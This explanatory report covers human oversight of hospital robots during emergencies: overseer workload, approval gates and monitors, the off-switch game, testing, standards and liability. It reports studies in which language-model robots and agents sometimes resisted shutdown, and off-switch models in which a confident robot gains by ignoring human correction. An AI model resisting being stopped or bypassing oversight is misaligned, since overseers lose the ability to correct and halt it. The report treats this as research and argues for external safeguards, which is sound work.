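A hospital might want a remote overseer to approve orders and settle doubtful cases. Suppose one person oversees twelve robots, each robot sends two requests an hour, and a request takes 90 seconds on average to handle. The overseer then receives 24 requests an hour and spends 2,160 of the 3,600 seconds handling them, which is 60% of the time.

The wait is longer than that figure suggests, because requests arrive at random and some come while the overseer is dealing with another. In the simplest queueing model, which also assumes that the time per request varies widely, the average wait is

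*W* = *ρs* / (1 − *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the share of time the overseer is busy and *s* is the average time per request. With *ρ* = 0.6 and *s* = 90, *W* is 135 seconds. Dealing with the request takes another 90 seconds, so the robot gets its answer after nearly four minutes on average. In the same model, 40% of requests get attention at once, but 16% wait more than five minutes. If every request took exactly 90 seconds, the average wait would halve to about 68 seconds.

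All these waits are too long in a cardiac arrest. Small changes in staffing or the number of robots make a large difference:

| Arrangement | Share of time each overseer is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 robots, one overseer | 30% | 39 seconds |
| 12 robots, one overseer | 60% | 135 seconds |
| 16 robots, one overseer | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 20 robots, one overseer | 100% | Grows without limit |
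| 12 robots, two overseers sharing one queue | 30% | 9 seconds |

Adding a second overseer cuts waiting times by far more than half, because both are rarely busy at the same moment. Moving emergencies to the front of the queue helps less, because rare emergencies still wait an average of 54 seconds while the overseer finishes the current request. To avoid that wait, the overseer would have to drop routine work immediately, which is reasonable if that work is helping a robot get past a laundry cart.

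The model's results are probably optimistic, because they depend on the robots' requests being unrelated. One fire alarm could make all twelve robots request help within the same minute.

A hospital may have a legal duty to provide human oversight, but naming an overseer does not guarantee a timely answer. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes rules for high-risk AI under which human review counts as available only if a qualified reviewer can finish it before the deadline, given the length of the queue and the reviewer's workload. By that standard, a person overseeing twelve robots is available to help with a blocked corridor but not with a cardiac arrest, when the robot should turn to the doctor beside it instead.

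### Approval gates

An approval gate is software that blocks certain actions until a person agrees to them. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested one on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base that shared its workspace with people. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. When the researchers removed the gate, every such request went ahead.

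The simulation generated the approvals at random, so the test doesn't measure whether a real person would approve the right requests. Commands in this design can reach the robot only through the gate, so the perfect score is unsurprising and mainly confirms that the software works as specified.

The gate's checks took less than a millionth of a second, so almost all the delay in a real hospital would come from waiting for a person. That person may not read a request closely after approving fifty harmless ones in a row. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI systems, describes exercises in which human evaluators missed what software was doing partly because they had become inattentive and trusting.

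A gate also does little once an action has started. In the same simulation, the software that monitored actions in progress detected 61.3% of rule violations overall, but only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close. Qin and colleagues explain that the check for people was off in most of the simulated settings. A hospital robot could miss people in the same way if somebody selected the wrong setting.

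Under Zabolotnii's rules, an approval lapses if the evidence behind it changes before the robot acts. If the doctor agrees that both porters can go, but the nurse then asks one of them to take over compressions, the robot should ask again before ordering them to leave.

Zabolotnii also compared two methods of deciding whether to allow an action. One adds up warning signs and blocks the action if the total is too high. The other blocks the action if any required check fails. The test used 174 invented cases in which a coding program tried to change a file. With its original settings, the scoring method let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. With settings adjusted in hindsight, it matched the other method in every case.

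This somewhat supports placing fixed limits around the formula for giving orders. But the strict rule let through 35 of 79 actions that it should have blocked in new cases, which another AI model wrote without seeing the rules. The rule had no check for the problems these cases raised.

### When nobody answers

Both designs are cautious by default. Zabolotnii's rules make the system wait or stop if no reviewer is available in time, and never allow it to approve its own request. Qin and colleagues' system halts all actions if its control layer fails, though they acknowledge that halting could cause failures when time is critical.

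This default works well for orders to leave, because the usual cost of giving no order is a crowded corridor. It is wrong for any action whose interruption would hurt the patient:

| What the robot is doing or wants to do | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|
| Order someone to leave | Give no order, and keep alerting staff |
| Start moving a patient | Stay put with the patient secure |
| Continue chest compressions | Continue, and call for someone to take over |
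| Bring a defibrillator to the team | Continue at a safe speed |
| Warn people about an oxygen leak | Warn them at once, without asking |

If clinicians have approved the actions in the last three rows in advance, for stated conditions, the robot is not approving its own requests. Clinicians can discuss those conditions in a meeting, when they have more time to think than during a cardiac arrest. The advance approval should cover as little as possible. For instance, permission to bring a defibrillator doesn't include permission to clear a path by ordering people out.

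### The off-switch game

A stop control is useful only if the machine leaves it working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when a machine would have a reason to do so. In the model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much the person would value a planned action. The robot can act at once without consulting the person; switch itself off, which has a value of zero; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

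If the person always judges correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once. The person allows the action when its value *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*. Waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), because switching the robot off replaces every negative value with zero. Waiting is therefore better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad.

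Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a software assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. If the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, because the user would like the hotel in 60% of cases, with an average value of 30 in those cases.

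The advantage shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident, and errors can then remove it. The user may misjudge, or the assistant may mishear "yes" as "no". Neth calculates the effect for a confident assistant, and the same method gives the figure for the uncertain one:

| Possible value of the hotel | Booking at once | Asking first | Asking stops being worthwhile if answers are wrong more than |
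|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% of the time |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% of the time |

An uncertain robot therefore has reason to listen even to people who often make mistakes, but if it is confident, it may have reason to ignore people who are nearly always right. In a noisy corridor, a robot could easily mishear more than 1.2% of answers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch, because the right action is clear and the child can't judge it. They also studied people who make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from waiting is

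Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π* is the probability that the person allows the action, and *π*′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices follow the action's real value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if people pressed the switch at random. When the second term is larger, the robot does better by not waiting.

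Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, so making the robot less sure of itself helps only up to a point. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise concludes that a robot that is too uncertain asks for help so often that it becomes inefficient. If each of the twelve robots asked the remote overseer for help three times an hour instead of two, the overseer would be busy 90% of the time and the average wait would rise from 135 seconds to 13.5 minutes.

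Later work has both supported and limited the result. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, rebuilt the model with software that learns from the choices of people with limited judgement. They confirmed that a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what people want, though this does not mean that uncertainty is enough. Neth adds that a machine that gives extra weight to worst cases may prefer not to learn what people want, because the answer could mislead it.

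*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the deletion program works with. If the assistant always waits for permission, the average result is worth 1. If it runs the older, less dangerous program without asking and waits for permission only with the newer one, the average is 1.75. In this example, even a perfectly rational person does better with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking.

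Information is split in the same way in the corridor, since the robot may have an oxygen reading that the doctor can't see, while the doctor knows why the daughter is there. Garber and colleagues show that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. The robot should therefore include its evidence in the request: "High oxygen reading beside the bed. Should the visitors leave?" Sharing only some of the information is less dependable, because in some versions of the model, giving the person more information made the machine defer less often.

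The model also leaves out any downside to asking. In the hotel example, the uncertain assistant should stop asking once a question reduces the payoff by more than 8, and the confident one once it reduces the payoff by more than 0.5. Each question at a resuscitation takes some of the doctor's attention, so a robot designed on this principle would have less reason to ask there than almost anywhere else.

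These results make the game a useful guide to when a robot should ask before giving an order, but a poor basis for an emergency stop. A robot that followed the mathematics would have to judge whether the person pressing the button was rational enough to obey. It might treat the crying daughter like the toddler, even if she had seen that the robot's arm was about to hit the nurse. The stop should therefore work however rational the robot judges the person to be.

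### Whether AI-driven robots accept being stopped

Some philosophers think the worry that machines will resist being stopped is overstated. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a request to stop is itself evidence that something is wrong, so a machine that cares about human preferences should often want to stop when asked. The paper responds to arguments about AI causing human extinction, but the point also applies to a robot that hears a nurse shout "Stop!"

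Tests on actual systems have produced mixed results. In one test case in *HODAgent* (2026), a humanoid robot's log showed no further movement after a spoken stop took effect. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reported that a robot run by a language model sometimes resisted being stopped, although explicit instructions made this rarer. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested software agents without bodies and found that some models obeyed a stop signal during a task more reliably than others, but that stopping was reliable only when something outside the model enforced it. In a follow-up to an earlier experiment, cited by Thorstad, resistance disappeared once the instructions were clearer.

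*The Law of Stop* cautions that such tests use artificial situations, that the models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often resistance happens in ordinary use. None of the tests involved a medical robot during an emergency. A hospital therefore can't estimate how likely its own robot is to resist, but it can choose a design in which resistance matters less. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that safety training inside a model can't guarantee safe movement, and that robots need separate safeguards the model can't bypass. This is a position paper without an experiment, but it agrees with long-standing practice in machine safety, where the stop button has its own circuit.

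Some of the other interventions can also have a hardware backup. A switch that cuts power to the loudspeaker will silence a mistaken order even if the software does not respond to "Cancel that", and a mechanical brake release lets a porter push the robot away. There is no hardware backup for correcting the robot's judgement, because only the software can record that the daughter is interpreting. If the robot tells her to leave again after the doctor has corrected it, staff should mute it, move it aside if it is not supporting the patient, and carry on without it.

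## Testing the behaviour and the rules that apply

A hospital should use drills to check whether its robot sends interpreters away or fails to respond to "Cancel that" before staff rely on it in an emergency such as a cardiac arrest. No standard test covers the whole sequence of stopping, ordering people to leave and accepting correction, so the measures and stages proposed here combine methods from separate fields.

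### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Time to clear | From the first word of the order until the last person addressed has left the stated area | Leaving out people who never went |
| Wrongful orders | As a share of the chances to give one | Testing scenes in which nobody is needed |
| Added hands-off time | Hands-off time with the robot, minus the figure for the same scenario without it | Comparing a practised team with a new one |
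| Stopping delay | From the button press, shout or step into the robot's path until the robot stands still | Testing without a load, on a dry floor |
| Successful overrides | Attempts to cancel, stop, take over or correct that work in time and stay in force, as a share of all attempts | Counting only the attempts that the robot registered |

Testers need to count the times the robot should have ordered someone out and didn't, as well as its wrongful orders, because a robot that never orders anyone out would give no wrongful orders. They should count a wrongful order even if the person ignores it, because the next person may obey.

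Attempts to override the robot are easy to miscount. If a nurse shouts "Stop" and the microphone misses it, the robot's log will not record the attempt. Testers therefore need a separate camera and someone to review the recording.

### How many trials are enough

If the robot gives a wrongful order in a proportion *r* of trials, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With *r* at 1%, that chance falls below 5% at 299 trials, so a developer who sees no wrongful orders in 299 trials can claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. To allow one wrongful order, the developer needs 473 trials, and to allow two, 628. The developer has to choose among these plans before testing starts. If engineers change the software after a failure, they have to restart the count.

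Each needed person whom the robot could wrongly send away counts as one trial. If the robot wrongly sent away 1% of these people, it would make at least one such mistake in about 3% of emergencies with three of them in the corridor.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same scene are not. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenes run ten times each, and results within a scene have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, giving the equivalent of about 107 independent trials. Zero failures would then show only that the failure rate is below about 2.8%. Trials with new scenes and new actors therefore provide more information than repeats.

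Hands-off time needs a different calculation because it is an average. If hands-off time has a standard deviation of 5 seconds between teams, detecting an extra 2 seconds with 80% probability takes about 100 teams with the robot and 100 without. If each team instead does the drill both ways, in random order, and the correlation between its two results is 0.6, about 40 teams are enough. The 5 seconds and the 0.6 are assumptions that a pilot study should replace.

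### From simulation to supervised use

1. **Simulation.** Engineers run thousands of computer-generated corridors, varying who is present, what they wear and when their roles change. This finds mistakes cheaply, but it cannot show whether real people would obey.
2. **The robot without a team.** Engineers measure stopping delay with dummies, full loads, wet floors and a flat battery, and disconnect sensors one at a time.
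3. **Drills with actors.** Real clinical teams treat a manikin while actors play the daughter, the visitors and the person filming. The script settles in advance who should stay. Some actors should refuse to go, and one should play a needed person who obeys an order meant for somebody else.
4. **Silent running.** The robot attends real emergencies and records which orders it would have given, without saying them. Two clinicians who haven't seen its choices later judge who was needed.
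5. **Supervised use.** The robot speaks only after a member of staff approves each order.

If anyone giving treatment leaves because of the robot, the robot should go back to drills. Most of the evidence has to come from drills because real emergencies are too rare. A robot that attended two cardiac arrests a week would take nearly three years to reach 300. A drill programme of that size would be large but feasible, since 366 teams took part in the study on agitated relatives.

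At every stage the log should record the sensor readings, the person the robot addressed, its exact words, its reason and level of confidence, who moved, who approved or cancelled the decision, and the software version. It should also record orders that the robot considered but withheld, so that the hospital can calculate errors as a share of all the orders considered. The robot's clock has to match the defibrillator's, or nobody can tell whether compressions stopped before or after the robot spoke. People's positions and roles will usually be enough for this, so the hospital can delete images of their faces early.

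### What 97 successes out of 105 support

*Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (Snowdy, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most closely related published tests of a robot helping in an emergency. At Northeastern University, the team had a Toyota Human Support Robot open doors ahead of people leaving a building and bring rescue equipment to responders. The robot had to find the door button and the equipment, then decide whether to press the button, yield to someone nearby, go through a door that a person was holding, or fetch the equipment first. It chose using a behaviour tree, a branching set of rules that selects the next task based on what the robot detects.

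The robot succeeded in 97 of 105 trials, or 92%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 96%, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 25 to one in seven. This is good evidence that the robot can usually handle a doorway with people around it.

The overall figure is weaker support for any single decision. Snowdy and colleagues' trials covered three simulated scenarios and four or five with the physical robot (the two published abstracts differ). An even split would give about 13 to 15 trials per scenario, and even 13 successes in 13 trials would be compatible with a failure rate of about 20%. The overall figure also depends on the mix of scenarios, which would be different in a hospital.

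The robot made way for people and never told them to leave, so the trials can't be used to estimate how often it would wrongly order people to leave. Even 105 trials with no wrongful orders would only have shown that the rate was below about 3%.

### What a machine-checked monitor proves

Testing covers only some situations, while a proof can cover every situation that a program's inputs can describe. In *LEANSAFEHRC*, Rashid (2026) used Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs about programs, to write a safety monitor for robots that work beside people. The code that runs is the same code that the proofs describe, so no one has to show separately that the two match.

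The monitor takes in the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, whether there is an emergency signal, and the robot's operating mode. It first sets a risk level from the distance. Excessive speed raises the risk to at least "warning", excessive force raises it to at least "danger", and an emergency signal raises it to "emergency". These checks can never lower the risk. Each level leads to one action:

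| Risk | Action | Actions the policy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Continue | All four |
| Warning | Slow down | Slow down or either kind of stop |
| Danger | Protective stop | Either kind of stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop | Emergency stop only |

Rashid proved that, for every combination of inputs and settings, the monitor picks the mildest action its policy allows and lets the robot continue unrestricted only when it has assessed the risk as safe. In seven example scenarios, from an empty workspace to an emergency, the monitor chose the expected actions.

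Rashid's proofs cover how the monitor handles the inputs it receives, but not whether the sensors are accurate. If a laser fails to detect the daughter's hand and the software reports that nobody is present, the monitor can apply its rules correctly and still conclude that the robot may continue. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a robot or to live data.

The proof also doesn't cover the monitor's settings. The robot described earlier needed 0.96 metres to stop from walking pace. If a hospital set the monitor's stopping distance at 0.8 metres, every theorem would still be true, but the robot would hit people. The monitor also checks each moment separately, so it cannot account for someone approaching fast.

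The policy would need to change for a medical robot because it treats an emergency stop as acceptable at every level of risk. That suits an assembly line but not a machine that is compressing someone's chest. Rashid accepts that applications with different risks or responses would need new definitions and new proofs.

The method could still be useful for the fixed limits on orders. A developer could use it to prove that the robot never orders away anyone the software has marked as giving treatment. The developer would then need drills to measure how often the software marks the right people.

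### The DARPA Triage Challenge final

The largest recent trial of robots working among casualties was the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge, held at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas, from 5 to 13 November 2026. The robots had to find and assess casualties, represented by actors and manikins, without touching them. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), four separate tests, called gates, covered finding casualties, sorting them quickly by urgency, identifying injuries, and measuring heart and breathing rates.

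In the first gate, the score depended on how early a team found each casualty:

*S* = 100 × max(0, Σ(*L* − 0.5*K*) / *CT*)

Every five seconds, the organisers took the number of casualties a team had found so far and subtracted half the number of false reports it had made so far. They added up these results and divided the sum by the total number of casualties times the number of five-second intervals. Without the cap on the number of reports, a team would therefore gain on average by reporting anything it thought more than one-third likely to be a casualty. That threshold is sensible when a medic will check the report, but it is far too low for ordering someone out of a corridor.

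The medic-and-machine lane was closer to hospital work. Drones went in first, followed by medics and ground robots. The medics had at least an hour's introduction to the software and carried phones showing where the casualties were and which were urgent. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the scoring weights: 25% each for locating and for sorting casualties quickly, 20% for severely injured casualties whom medics treated before they "died", and 15% each for setting evacuation priorities and for choosing whom to put on the first vehicles. Teams earned a 15-point bonus if their machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time. Only the top four teams from the gates could enter, and they needed a working display for the medics and at least 60% autonomy in each run through the first three gates.

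Scoring compared the teams with one another, not with medics working alone, so it cannot show how many lives the robots added.

Every team also had to demonstrate its emergency stops before it could compete, and organisers checked them again at the event. DARPA required three kinds:

| Stop | Who uses it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Team's wireless stop | The team | A ground robot must be still within 30 seconds, and all of a team's robots within 60; drones hover or return |
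| Organisers' wireless stop | DARPA | Pauses ground robots without cutting their power, so that legged ones don't fall; optional for drones |
| Red button on the robot | Anyone recovering it | Motionless within 5 seconds; the button latches and needs a twist to release |

The stop button was compulsory on robots over 10 kg. If a safety officer triggered the wireless stop, only the team's human supervisor could reset it. Giving different people the authority to stop and restart a robot also suits a hospital. A collision with a casualty ended the run.

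The time limits would be much too loose beside a patient. Ground robots could travel at 5 metres per second and had to stay 2 metres from casualties. A robot that slowed evenly from that speed over the full 5 seconds would travel 12.5 metres. The rules required ground robots to stop immediately on the wireless signal, so the time limits were a backup, and the distance rule did more to protect people.

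Organisers marked off a zone around each team's controls and counted any entry into it as human control, regardless of what the robot's own records contained. This method would transfer well to hospitals, which could count overrides without relying on the robot's records.

In the gate for vital signs, robots could ask the actors to keep still, and those who were able did so for up to 30 seconds. The organisers had told the actors to comply, so the exercise doesn't show whether people would otherwise obey a robot. The scoring had no category for getting bystanders to move.

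The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won the $1.5 million grand prize in the DARPA Triage Challenge with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots from Boston Dynamics, as Violante (2026) reported in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. The final scenario was an open-air market just after a tornado, with 54 casualties in collapsed buildings, basements and cars, on the ground, or walking about asking for help. The team had come third in 2024 and second in 2025, according to the university's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*. The win is evidence that the team's robots can find and sort casualties in a chaotic scene better than rival systems, but it doesn't show whether they could tell a helper from an onlooker.

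### Robot standards that leave medical robots out

The best-known robot safety standards do not fill these gaps because they do not cover medical robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, for industrial robots, excludes medical and healthcare robots. The draft second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers physical contact between robots and people but is not intended for medical applications. ISO has listed the draft as awaiting formal approval, so developers should check whether it has since replaced the 2014 edition.

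A third project, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, aims to set common requirements for industrial and service robots. The working draft excludes medical devices, robots that transport or lift people, and hazardous ultraviolet light. Much of it would therefore not apply to a patient carrier or a disinfection robot, even if regulators did not class the machine as a medical device.

Medical robots fall under IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment. It requires "basic safety", meaning no unacceptable risk from physical hazards such as shock or crushing, in normal use or after any single fault. It also requires "essential performance", meaning that the manufacturer must identify the clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk, and keep the risk of losing them acceptable. Compression is such a function for a chest-compression machine. If equipment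 has an emergency stop, using it must not create a new unacceptable risk. More specific standards cover some types of robot, such as IEC 80601-2-77 for surgical robots.

A delivery cart that carries a defibrillator is harder to classify. The defibrillator is medical equipment, but the cart may be an ordinary service robot unless its maker claims a medical purpose for it. The tests the robot has to pass can therefore depend on the purpose its maker states.

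### What European and US law require

| Law | Robots it is likely to cover | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI that is, or is a safety component of, a medical device needing outside assessment | 2 August 2027 in the 2024 text; 2 August 2028 at the latest under the delay proposed in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI for emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 in the 2024 text; 2 December 2027 at the latest under the same proposal |
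| EU Machinery Regulation | Mobile robots and other machinery, including some medical devices | 20 January 2027 |
| US quality rules for medical devices | Any robot that is a medical device, with some exemptions | 2 February 2026 |

The European Commission proposed the delay to the AI Act in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. Makers should check the current consolidated text before relying on the later dates.

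Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state". This covers both pressing an emergency stop button and giving an instruction such as "Cancel that". A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would struggle to show that its oversight was effective if one person had to oversee twelve robots and had no time to respond to them. The Act also requires automatic logs, which the hospital must normally keep for at least six months.

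The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, generally requires an emergency stop. Releasing the stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function that lets a person stop them, start them or send them to a safe position remotely. That person may do so only when they can see, directly or indirectly, where the machine is moving and working. Under EU medical device law, a device that is also a machine must meet the machinery requirements that are more specific than that law's own.

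**In the United States**, the FDA regulates a robot as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker may need clearance, a De Novo classification or full premarket approval, depending on the risk and whether a similar device exists. The quality rules now incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for managing device design, production and complaints. US device law has no general equivalent of Article 14, so requirements for human control come from the conditions the FDA sets for each type of device, as with ultraviolet robots.

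Makers must usually report a death or serious injury to the FDA within 30 days if their device may have caused or contributed to it. Hospitals have ten working days to report such a death to the FDA and the maker, and a serious injury to the maker. A robot's wrongful order could require a report even if every part of the robot worked as designed, for instance if a nurse obeyed the order and the patient died.

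None of these laws sets out when a machine may order a person to leave, so a robot could comply with all of them and still send the daughter away.

### Whose order it is, and who answers for it

A robot has no legal authority of its own, so it can only give orders on behalf of someone who does. A hospital can generally ask visitors to leave its premises and can direct its own staff. A fire officer usually has statutory powers to clear a building. In the street, a hospital's robot has neither source of authority, so it can only warn people or ask them to move.

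Patients are in a different position from visitors. US law requires hospitals with emergency departments to examine anyone who comes asking for emergency care and to stabilise those who need it. A robot that sent away someone waiting to be seen could cause the hospital to break this law.

The hospital should write down whose authority the robot uses, for which reasons, in which areas and for how long. The robot can then name the right person when it gives an order. If someone refuses to leave, only staff or security can take further action.

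Suppose the robot wrongly orders the patient's daughter out, nobody left in the room can tell the doctor about an allergy, and the patient is harmed. Liability depends on the country and on what went wrong. If the software misclassified her while the hospital was using it as instructed, the first claim is likely to be against the maker. If the hospital had lowered the confidence required for an order, or skipped the training, a claim against the hospital becomes more likely. If the doctor approved the order, the hospital will often be liable as the doctor's employer, though this may depend on whether a careful doctor would have done the same with the information on the screen.

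The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation from manufacturers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, so a missing log could count against the manufacturer. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a relative might be able to claim as well as the patient.

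In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the United States Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had full premarket approval. Makers of devices cleared through an easier route, based on similarity to an existing device, generally lack that protection.

Human approval can also move blame onto someone who had no real chance to prevent the mistake. A remote overseer who sees a cropped picture labelled "visitor, 94%" and has five seconds to answer can hardly make a considered decision about the daughter. The log should record what the overseer could see and how long they had, so that investigators can look at the people who designed the screen and set the workload as well as the person who pressed "approve".
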